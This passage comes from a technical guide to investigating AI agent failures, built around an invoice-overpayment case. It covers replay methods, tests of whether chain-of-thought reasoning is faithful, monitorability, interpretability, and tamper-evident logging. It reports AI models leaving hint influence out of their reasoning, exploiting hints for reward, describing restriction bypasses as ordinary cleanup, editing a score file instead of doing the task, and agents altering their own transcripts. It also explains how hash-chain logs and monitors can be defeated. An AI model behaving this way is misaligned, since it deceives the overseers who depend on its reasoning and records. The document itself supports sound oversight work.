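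The least avoidable problem is that identical calls can produce different outputs. Shah explains that this happens even at temperature 0 because a vendor's servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the rounding errors in the arithmetic. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, resent requests with the same text and seed to a model hosted by another company. None of the four pairs of outputs they could compare matched. On servers they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs is a tiny sample, and the company may have ignored the seed, but an investigator who uses a hosted model should expect variation and compare outcome rates over many runs.

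A provider may also change or retire the model. Only the calls after the edited one need to run again, so the invoice test would still work without the summariser's model if calls 3 and 4 used another model and the investigator wrote the new summary by hand. If the root model has gone, a replay with its successor tests a different agent. Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy. For a hosted model under an unversioned name, only the placebo can show that something has changed. If the original summary now leads to payment in 2 of 20 runs, the model or something else has probably changed, and any comparison describes the new version.

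Some actions can't be repeated. Nobody wants 40 more payments to the supplier, or 40 emails to a customer. A harness can stop at the decision, as in the invoice test, or give the agent simulated tools. Shah's demonstrations use simulated ones, and he leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Replaying the tools' recorded replies works only while the agent makes the same requests as before, and that doesn't last long. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* describes a test in which

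 a web-browsing agent had to start without the first action it had originally chosen. In this 2026 case study, the original and changed runs picked the same next action only 28% of the time, and the pages they reached shared about half of their words. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation, but recorded replies would have been useless after one step in most of these runs.

An edited history can also contradict the state of the world. Suppose the investigator wants to know how the agent behaves after the payment, and edits its history to show that it paid 40,000 euros, while the bank's records still show 48,000. If the agent checks the balance, it finds a mismatch that no real run would contain, and its reaction isn't evidence about the original decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring the state from before the event, or changing the history and the world together.

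The hardest fault to notice is a restored state that looks complete but isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated this in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and let a fixed script continue from it, with no model involved. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Different tool calls failed because the saved state included every file and message but not the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers.

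Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they all had the same fault, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed it. The final scores agreed too, because the script retried failed tools until they worked. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the random number generator's position, every restored run matched the original. They got equally good results by re-executing the recorded steps from the beginning. They didn't measure whether mismatches between restored and original runs change a model's behaviour.

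### What authors should report

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. It has two parts.

A claim that a call influenced the agent's decision needs experimental support. The investigator restores the agent's state, removes or changes the supposed cause, and continues the run, repeating this unless the replay is exact. Anyone who uses a less demanding method, such as a judge that reads traces, should first test it on a representative set of cases that such experiments have settled, and publish its error rates.

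The replay also needs a measured agreement rate, called a replay certificate, which shows how closely a restored run with nothing changed matches the original or a separate reconstruction of it. If the claim concerns one exact sequence of events, the two should match step by step. If it concerns how often something happens, the rates should agree within a margin fixed in advance. Agreement should be measured on the same provider and set-up as the experiment, with evidence that the check would have caught a real difference.

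They name four kinds of change that such experiments can make, which in the invoice case would look like this:

| Change | Invoice case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error in the history | Add the cap to the summary | Whether the omission led to the payment |
| Attribute the same text to another source | Present "match" as an accountant's verdict | Whether the model trusts some sources more |
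| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the summary with an unrelated clause | Whether the content mattered or only the length |
| Insert an error | Remove the cap from a correct summary | Whether the omission alone is enough |

The second kind is easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved the same wrong claim between a model's own reasoning and text from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the source raised the models' rate of open correction by 23 to 93 points.

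Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that no earlier method for re-running agents reports the agreement rate they ask for. Shah's software, for instance, is designed to measure how often a replayed action matches the original, but his paper gives no figure. Canale and Soulis, whose benchmark Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't discuss, come close by checking every tool reply and including a placebo at each step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposal is a workshop paper, and neither of its two measurements applies the standard it proposes. Even so, the failed restorations are a good argument for the standard, and an investigator can follow most of it with little extra work. In the invoice case, that means reporting the 18 of 20 along with the 1 of 20, the exact model versions, and a check that the restored prompts match the recorded ones.

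### When either of two calls would have been enough

Changing one call at a time understates a call's influence when another call can take its place. Suppose two helpers each check a supplier, both report "supplier approved", and the agent pays if it sees at least one approval. If one report is removed, the agent still pays because of the other. The test therefore measures no effect for either report, although the agent would not have paid if both were missing.

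Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the Hawaii question to illustrate how this could happen in a search. The agent first reads that Lingle was the state's first Republican governor since 1962, which gives her party. If a later search returned another passage about her party, that passage would be very useful to a new reader, but deleting it would change nothing.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles this. Imagine adding the reports one by one, in every possible order, and crediting each with the change it makes when it arrives. Whichever report comes first takes the payment from "no" to "yes" and gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Each report comes first in one of the two orders, so its average is

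½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The same reasoning gives three interchangeable reports a third of the credit each. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, proves that duplicates always receive equal shares under its measure of value, and shows that removing them one at a time can underestimate what they contribute together. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if every agent in a team has an identical copy, removing any one of them has no effect, because the copy does its work.

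The opposite arrangement, in which a failure needs two mistakes at once, misleads in the other direction. Shah's second artificial model is of this kind. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and the effects add up to twice the total. Shapley values again divide the responsibility equally. For the two approvals, the possibilities are:

| Reports the agent sees | Pays if one is enough | Pays only if both are present |
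|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| The first only | Yes | No |
| The second only | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of removing one report | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| Shapley value | ½ for each | ½ for each |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, but a developer would have to act differently in each case. Correcting a single helper would stop a bad payment if the agent needs both approvals, but not if one is enough. An investigator should therefore publish the rows for each combination, not just the Shapley values.

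The number of combinations doubles with every call. Ten calls have 1,024 combinations, and replaying each one 20 times takes 20,480 runs. Shah's software estimates the shares from a random sample of orders and stops when it reaches a set budget. When several reports have the same content, a simpler approach is to remove them all at once and see whether the decision changes.

### Influence without an explanation

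The 85-point effect shows that the sentence about the cap changed what this agent did with this invoice, but not how. Call 3 may have compared 48,000 with 40,000 and found a discrepancy, or it may return "unclear" whenever a summary mentions a cap, whatever the amount. In the second case, the agent would refuse correct invoices too.

More replays can separate these two possibilities. The investigator changes the cap in the summary to 50,000 euros, which the invoice doesn't exceed. If the agent now pays, it is probably comparing the amounts, and if it still refuses, it is reacting to the mention of a cap. Other replays could reword the clause or move it to the end of the summary. An investigator can also edit a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there.

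Each variation adds a row to a table of inputs and outputs, and a long enough table can predict the agent's decisions well. But different computations can produce the same table, and they may lead to different decisions on an untested invoice. The results also apply only to this agent in this state, so a new model version, or another contract with the cap in a footnote, needs its own test.

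## What the models' written reasoning explains and what it leaves out

In the invoice run, call 3 answered "match", although its instructions required "unclear" for a contract summary without a price. The model may have overlooked the instruction, or mistaken another figure in the summary, say a 50,000-euro insurance limit, for the price. It may also answer "match" whenever both texts name the same supplier. A developer would fix each mistake differently, and replays can test only one variation at a time.

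Suppose the log also included text that the model wrote before its answer: "Limit 50,000, invoice 48,000, within limit." The investigator would then know which replay to run first. This text is called written reasoning, or chain of thought, and many current models produce it unprompted because their vendors train them to work through a problem before answering. It can also record things that don't appear in the model's outputs or actions, such as an agent considering whether to ask a person about the 48,000 euros and deciding not to.

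A model's written reasoning is evidence about how it reached its answer, but that evidence can be wrong or incomplete. The model writes the reasoning from the prompt, then writes the answer from both, so the prompt can influence the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. The reasoning may not mention everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the answer may not follow from the reasoning. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Reasoning can fall short by leaving out something that mattered or by including steps that made no difference.

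### Tests with planted hints

To find out whether a model's written reasoning leaves something out, researchers have to know what influenced its answer, so they usually plant an influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it.

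Chen and others at Anthropic (not the team behind TraceElephant) ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. The researchers also studied training that rewarded right answers. Models that learned to exploit hints for the reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

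Young (2026) repeated the design in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. In those cases, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Hints that invited the model to agree with a suggested answer were acknowledged less often than most, at 53.9%. An email to the invoice agent with the words "finance has already approved this" is a hint of the same kind, so the agent's reasoning may not mention the email even if it changed the decision.

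Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. A simpler explanation is that nobody asked them to list their influences, and a multiple-choice answer is short. Either way, a log that keeps only final answers loses most of the acknowledgements.

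The percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. In a related paper, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invite agreement, two of the methods gave the same classification barely more often than chance. A ten-point gap between two models from different studies may therefore not reflect a real difference between them. The percentages also depend on the content of the hint. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

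*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to judging faithfulness by whether the reasoning mentions the hint. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no effect on it, so searching for the hint's wording can err in both directions. The first argument is fair as a point about the word "faithful", since any short account of a long computation leaves things out, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know about the factor the text omitted.

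### Planting a false step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested the other failure, where the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. The method is a counterfactual replay in which the changed item is a step of the agent's own reasoning. An agent built on GPT-4o answers a question. Another model rewrites the first step of its reasoning so that it contradicts the original, and the agent continues from there, writing all the later steps and the answer afresh. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1. If that similarity is *S*, the answer's sensitivity to the step is

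*φ* = 1 − *S*.

A run counts as a violation if the contradiction was strong and the answer stayed essentially the same.

| Questions | Mean sensitivity | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Maths and logic | 0.329 | 20% |

In one science question, the planted step was a claim that people do not cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was still 97% similar to its original one. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "Reasoning Theater" and concludes that the model's decision comes from what it learned in training.

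That conclusion is too strong. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original view. An agent that catches a planted error is using its reasoning, but the test scores it the same as an agent that ignored its reasoning. Telling the two apart would require blocking the later steps, for instance by cutting the reasoning off after the false one. Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted the reasoning of earlier Claude models, and according to Young they found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a great deal from task to task.

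There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but reports an audit of 30 reasoning traces, and no division of 30 traces into three groups can produce both 92% and 96%. The study had no placebo replay and tested only one agent, which used a model from 2024. The contrast between the rows is still plausible, because a false step does little harm when a model already knows the answer, while the later steps of a calculation depend on the earlier results.

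### What a customer can log

These experiments had the complete reasoning text. A company that calls a large vendor's models usually doesn't get it.

| | OpenAI's hosted models | Anthropic's models | An open-weight model on the company's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Summary | On request | On request for newer models, by default for some older ones | Not needed |
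| Encrypted copy | On request | With each block of reasoning | Not needed |
| Length of the reasoning | A separate token count | Part of the output count | The company can count it |

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers from the time of GPT-5.5, gives an example response with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning that the customer cannot see. The guide also gives an example of a reasoning summary, for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary calls the question straightforward and mentions perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, and the answer is one sentence that names Paris. An investigator would learn next to nothing from the summary. For OpenAI's open-weight model, however, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host it to return the raw reasoning by default.

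According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the 2025 hint study, returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning, a restriction Anthropic says is meant to prevent misuse. On Claude Opus 4.7 and most later models, the reasoning field is empty by default. Several of the newest models may refuse if a developer asks them to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

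A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, so each summary comes from a sub-model call. The customer's trace has no span, prompt or model name for that call. The summary may leave things out, as the contract summary did. The rates from the hint tests don't apply to it, because they were measured on the raw text.

A log can be misleading or incomplete even with summaries switched on. Some Claude models write short progress updates for the user between tool calls. With summaries on, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning, and nothing distinguishes the two, so an investigator may mistake a message to the user for a private thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found up to 80% of summaries missing on long simulated cyberattack runs with GPT-6 Astra.

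#### What the encrypted copy is for

The customer can store the encrypted copy of the model's reasoning but can't read it. To continue a conversation, the customer sends the copy back unchanged with the next request, and the vendor's server decrypts it so that the model can carry on from its earlier reasoning. Reading it requires the vendor's cooperation, which OpenAI gave to the outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

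The rules for these copies also affect replays. On Anthropic's newest models, changing an earlier message while keeping the later history makes every block of reasoning after the change fail a check, and the server may reject the request. An investigator who wants to correct an old error and re-run only the last call would have to leave that reasoning out. The replay would then differ from the original in both the correction and the missing reasoning, so the placebo should leave the reasoning out too. The investigator also can't run Khanzadeh's test on these models, because the server doesn't accept edited reasoning in the latest message.

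Other losses produce no error message. A model can read the reasoning of only some other models, and the server drops the rest. If a harness falls back from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 halfway through a run, the second model continues without the first one's reasoning. Reasoning blocks from some models also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so an outside auditor who replays a recorded run from a separate account would get an agent without its earlier reasoning. Only a check for dropped blocks or a placebo replay would reveal the loss.

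### Reasoning along a chain of calls

Each call in an agent has its own reasoning, which is rarely passed to the next call. The root model in the invoice run received the word "match". Suppose it then reasoned, "The check confirms that the invoice agrees with the contract, so I will pay." This may faithfully describe how the model reached its decision in call 4, even though it is wrong about the contract. An investigator who read only this reasoning would learn that the root model relied on the check, but would have to open call 3 to learn what the check relied on.

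The reasoning for call 3 may be missing because the vendor hides it, because the harness logged only the final answer, or because the model never produced any. Some Claude models decide how much to think and can skip reasoning for a simple request, in which case the response contains no reasoning block. This is likely for helper calls that return a one-word verdict.

Even the full written reasoning from every call can explain less than it seems to, because each call may leave out the factor that decided its output. The path from the missing clause to the payment runs through calls 2, 3 and 4. If each call's reasoning names the decisive factor as often as the best model in Young's test acknowledged its hints, and the calls are independent, all three do so in 0.899³ = 73% of runs. At the worst model's rate, the figure is 0.397³ = 6%. Rates for hints in exam questions may not hold for invoices,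 so these figures only illustrate how the chance of a full explanation falls as calls are chained.

An investigator also has to know which reasoning a later call could read. In a multi-turn conversation, OpenAI's models lose their reasoning after each turn but keep the inputs and outputs. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, and some older ones keep only the current turn's. If the root model concluded in its first turn that the supplier had overcharged before, but wrote this only in its reasoning, it may have made its third-turn decision without that knowledge, even though the log contains it. A provenance graph should link a call to earlier reasoning only where the vendor's rules kept that reasoning in the context.

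### GPT-6 Astra writes less of its reasoning down

In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness. It means that a second model, the monitor, can tell from the reasoning what the first one did.

In one type of OpenAI test, the testers change something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took to solve a problem, or judge whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

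When the monitor saw only the reasoning, Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap comes from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. Its scores mostly recover at longer lengths, with two exceptions. One is a set of health questions that include a patient's opinion. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but its reasoning gives what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which is the failure the hint tests look for. Astra's final answers to these questions cite the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's do, so an investigator should read both the reasoning and the final answer.

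When Astra got around a restriction in a coding task, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the restriction. AISI found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than its predecessors' and with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

The clearest evidence that models can reason without text comes from tests where they must answer without writing any reasoning first. AISI used competition maths problems to measure how hard a problem each model could solve half the time under this condition, expressing difficulty as the time a person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes and Astra reached 30.9 minutes, though AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, a person can check whether 48,000 is more than 40,000 in a few seconds,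 so a model with anything like this ability does not need to write the comparison down.

Another test shows that a model's written reasoning can be unrelated to its answer. The testers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else in its reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, a mug and dust in the air, then gave the correct answer. Recalling a name takes little reasoning, so this result doesn't show that Astra could do the same on hard problems. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

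OpenAI hasn't settled on a cause for the change. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly to do more computation before each word. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't make Astra better at controlling the content of its reasoning.

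### How much weight the text can bear

The best argument for reading a model's written reasoning comes from OpenAI's tests, where monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Monitors also generally did better when the reasoning was longer. The advantage is clearest when different causes would produce the same action. For example, a model that does badly on a test may be incapable or may be holding back, and its answers alone can't show which. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that even unfaithful reasoning can be informative for monitoring, because a monitor needs only a correlation with bad behaviour, not an exact record of the computation. Reasoning is also more informative on hard tasks, because the model has to write out the steps it can't do internally.

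In the hint tests, however, some models left out the decisive influence more often than they mentioned it, and written reasoning has been getting shorter in at least one leading model. The researchers who value written reasoning most have long expected problems. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way of watching agents.

For an investigator the two sides fit together, because a mention and a silence don't carry the same weight. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the supplier's email influenced the decision, and that a model mentions such an email 5% of the time when it had no influence. (Both figures are invented.) Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the email mattered, for a model that acknowledges real influences 90% of the time and for one that does so 40% of the time:

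| Model acknowledges real influences | Chance of influence if the reasoning mentions the email | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 95% | 10% |
| 40% of the time | 89% | 39% |

If either model's written reasoning mentions the email, that is strong evidence that the email influenced the decision. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, that nearly rules the email out in the first row but tells an investigator very little in the second, and the investigator seldom knows which row applies. Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding possible causes but poor for ruling them out. A possible cause found this way is also easy to check by running a replay with the email removed.

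Asking the model afterwards why it answered "match" is worse than reading the reasoning it wrote at the time. The question starts a new call, in which the model reads the old context and writes a plausible reason. It has no record of the earlier computation beyond that text.

### Reading the computation itself

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, concludes from the decline that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Some techniques examine the numbers inside the network while it runs. Zheng and colleagues trained probes to find faulty steps this way, but a probe can only find what somebody has labelled in advance. A method from July 2026 translates the numbers into words without such labels.

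Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which every layer updates, and from the last layer's vector the model works out its next token. The lens estimates what a vector *h* in a middle layer would tend to make the model write, now or later. To build it, the researchers measure how a small change to the vector at that layer changes the last layer's vectors at the same and all later positions, and average this over a thousand prompts. The result is one matrix *J* for each layer:

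*J* = average of ∂(last-layer vector) / ∂*h*

To read a vector, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's own final step, a matrix *W* that turns a last-layer vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

The highest scores give a short list of words. Averaging over many prompts separates what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in a single sentence.

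In an example from Anthropic's paper summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude answers 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens shows it partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This swap is a counterfactual replay inside a single call, and it shows that the answer depended on the unwritten step. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

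The lens reads patterns that make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted these patterns, Claude could barely reason over several steps, and its summaries became worse than those of a much smaller model. It still classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before. In the invoice case, the lens might therefore show something about how the model wrote the contract summary, such as whether "limit" came up while it read page 31. Call 3 chose one word from a few options, which is closer to the tasks Claude could still do after the deletion, so the lens might show nothing relevant there.

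Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "price cap" would probably have to show up as "price" or "limit". The output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Somebody also has to interpret the words. "Manipulation" is easy to interpret beside a falsified file, but "limit" beside an invoice could mean a limit on the price or on the insurance.

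All of this requires access to the model's internals. Building the lens requires the weights and the gradients (the derivatives in the formula for *J*), and using it on a call requires the vectors from that call. Anthropic has these for Claude. A customer who calls Claude receives text, token counts and an encrypted block, and can't compute the vectors from them. Anthropic has released code for the method, and there is a public demonstration on open-weight models.

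A company that runs its checks on an open-weight model could therefore use the lens on a past mistake, even if it didn't save the vectors. Running the recorded prompt and output through the same weights reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences. This is another reason to log the exact text and model version.

If call 3 went to a closed model, the log shows the model's input and its answer, "match", but not why it gave that answer. The span also records 20 output tokens, which would include any hidden reasoning. The verdict takes one or two of them, leaving room for a short phrase at most. Any comparison the model made was therefore almost entirely unwritten, so even the vendor's full record of the reasoning would probably not explain the answer.

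## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

All the methods so far assume that the log is right. Suppose the company bought the invoice agent from a vendor, and the vendor also keeps the log. If the vendor has to pay for its agent's mistakes, it would benefit from a different log. An investigator should therefore ask three questions about the file:

- Has anybody changed a record? If somebody adds the price cap to the stored contract summary, call 2 looks faultless and call 3 gets the blame.

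- Is anything missing? Without the record of call 3, the root model appears to have paid without any check.

- Was each record true when the recorder wrote it? If the harness sent only the first 30 pages of the contract but logged the whole document, the log is wrong even though nobody has touched it.

### A chain of three records

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the recorder computes each record's hash from the record's own text together with the hash of the record before it:

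*h*ₙ = SHA-256(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function whose codes are 64 characters long. The first record has no predecessor, so the recorder uses 64 zeros. For the first three calls of the invoice run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters, the chain looks like this:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call 1 returned an amount of 48,000 euros | 0000 | 7c1e |
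| 2 | Call 2 returned a summary without a cap | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Call 3 returned "match" | a94b | 30f2 |

Somebody now adds the cap to the summary in record 2. A checking program recomputes the hash from the new text and gets 5d08, but the file has a94b. If the editor changes a94b to 5d08, record 2 is consistent again, but record 3 still has a94b as its previous hash. Correcting that changes record 3's own hash from 30f2 to e617, which no longer matches the previous hash in the next record. The editor therefore has to recalculate every hash up to the end of the file.

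Brian Kuan's open-source package halo-record builds chains like this for AI agents, with one record for each model call, tool call, data access or approval. According to its documentation, *halo-record*, the package converts every record to a standard form before hashing it, because two programs can store the same record with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash. Anyone can then check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

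### Rebuilding the chain, and the outside witness

Recalculating the hashes is easy because the method is public and a laptop can process a million short records in seconds. The vendor can therefore delete record 2 and link record 3 directly to record 1. Record 3's previous hash becomes 7c1e, its own hash becomes, say, b2d9, and the two remaining records form a valid chain.

An operator who holds its own chain can rebuild it after deleting or editing a record, so the chain proves neither that the log is complete nor that its records are unaltered. Kuan's documentation acknowledges that such a chain can't prove completeness, but overstates its protection by claiming it proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. Readers raised this objection under *Show HN*, brian_kuan's announcement of the package on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One concluded that a chain makes sense only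 if the operator publishes its entries quickly, and Kuan agreed.

The package therefore supports a witness, someone the operator doesn't control who regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. After call 3, the witness stores 3 and 30f2, and learns nothing about the invoices from them. If the vendor later deletes record 2 and rebuilds the chain, the log will have two records instead of three. Adding a dummy record would restore the count, but the third record's hash would no longer be 30f2. Once the log has grown to thousands of records, a checker can use the stored count to find the record whose hash should match.

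| What happens to the log | Chain alone | Chain with a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits one record and nothing else | Detects it | Detects it |
| Somebody edits or deletes a record, then rebuilds the chain | Misses it | Detects it if the witness had already stored that record's hash or a later one |
| Somebody cuts off the most recent records | Misses it | Detects it on the same condition |
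| The recorder never writes a record | Misses it | Misses it |
| The recorder writes a false record | Misses it | Misses it |

Cutting off the end of a log is the easiest of these because the remaining records need no new hashes. The documentation for *arcaeon ledger*, another hash-chain logger, lists it first among the things a chain can't rule out.

The witness gives more protection the more often the vendor sends it a hash. If the vendor deposits one hash an hour, it has up to an hour to change a new record unnoticed. Kuan points out that a missed deposit is visible, although somebody has to be watching for it.

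A witness can't reveal a record that was never written, because the witness's count and hash will match the log the vendor did write. Kuan's documentation overstates what a witness can do when it mentions unwritten records as a reason for having one. To find these gaps, an investigator needs records that someone else made for other purposes, such as the model vendor's bill or the bank statement. If the bank statement shows a payment to the supplier and the trace has no span for it, the trace is incomplete.

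Outside records also help with false entries. *Arcaeon ledger* notes that "a tamper-evident record of a hallucination is still a hallucination with a checksum." But an investigator should distinguish a false entry from an accurate record of a bad output. If call 2 returned a misleading summary, a record showing this is true, and the investigator needs it. A record showing that call 2 read the whole contract is false if the harness sent only part of it, and only a second recorder closer to the model could show this.

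Someone other than the vendor also has to act as the witness, because the customer learns nothing from a witness the vendor runs. Customers can do it themselves by collecting the two numbers every day. When a reader on Hacker News complained that no well-known organisation hosts a witness, Kuan agreed. He plans to fund the project by selling a hosted one. He told Help Net Security, for its August 2026 article *Halo-record*, that most users of the package so far were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

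Wang, Zhang and colleagues surveyed work on tracing agents and found few reports of tamper-evident traces, though some systems may protect their logs without mentioning it. Still, a developer who copies a published tracing system will probably have to add this protection.

### A recorder the agent can't reach

The agent could change the log, as could the vendor. Halo-record runs inside the agent's own process because, Kuan explains, a recorder placed between the agent and the model would capture only prompts and replies, and would miss a database read or an email sent by the agent's own code. This is an advantage, but it also puts the recorder and its file within reach of an agent that can run code. Agents have altered their own transcripts, and a hash chain doesn't protect the log if the agent can rebuild the chain.

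The recorder is safer as a separate program, running under its own account and preferably on another machine. The agent can then add records but can't change or delete existing ones. Requests to models and tools also pass through the recorder, which holds the passwords those requests need. In the invoice case, the agent couldn't pay the supplier without the recorder logging the amount, because the agent wouldn't have the payment system's password.

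A developer can combine the two designs, with a recorder inside the agent for detail and one outside for reliability. The log then has to show which recorder wrote each record, as Halo-record does by tagging each one with its source. When their records conflict, the investigator should normally rely on the outside recorder's version.

Moving the recorder to a separate machine protects the log from the agent but not from the vendor, who may run both machines, so the customer still needs a witness independent of the vendor.

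### Evidence and privacy

A complete log of the invoice agent would contain bank details, contract terms and employees' names. Recording more data increases both the damage a leak would do and the number of people with a legal interest in having parts of the log deleted.

Halo-record avoids this by never storing raw inputs. For each tool call, it stores a hash of the arguments and a short summary, after removing text that matches common patterns for passwords and personal data. Pattern matching will miss a sentence such as "the supplier's director is seriously ill". To prove which prompt the harness sent, the investigator can rebuild it from the contract and the template, hash it, and compare the result with the stored hash. If the hashes match, the text is identical. If they don't, the investigator can't tell whether the difference is an extra space or the whole of page 31.

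A hash of the contract summary is nearly useless on its own. Call 2 generated the text, so there may be no other copy, and a re-run could produce different wording. An investigator with only the hash could show that a summary existed, but not that it left out the cap, the omission that explains the case.

Short outputs are an exception. Call 3 had only a few possible verdicts, so the investigator can hash each one and see which matches. But anyone who steals the log can recover phone numbers or salaries the same way. A recorder can prevent this by adding a random secret to each text before hashing it and storing the secrets separately for investigators.

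A reasonable compromise is to put only the hashes in the chain and keep the full text in a separate store with tighter access and a deletion date. OpenTelemetry already recommends separate storage for prompts in production, so a developer would only have to add a hash to each reference. An investigator can then check the text against its hash to see whether anyone has changed it. The company can delete the text without breaking the chain, whereas deleting text from inside a chained record would break it. Hashing each message separately also lets the company remove a name from one message without spoiling the check on the others. But once the text is deleted, the investigator has only a hash that nobody can read, so the company has to decide how long it might need the text.

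### How long the text survives

A company that doesn't keep the text of its model calls may not be able to get it from the model provider later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports the providers' policies as of May 2025. Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing, unless the law required it. These periods may have changed since, but under a 30-day limit, the text would be gone by the time an accountant found the overpayment three months later.

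Ezell and colleagues propose what developers and the companies that deploy agents should put in an incident report, and what they should keep in case investigators ask for it:

| | In the report | Kept, and shared on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A redacted log, or its non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the models and the other components, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, settings, links to public documentation | Change logs for each version, and documentation on training and testing |
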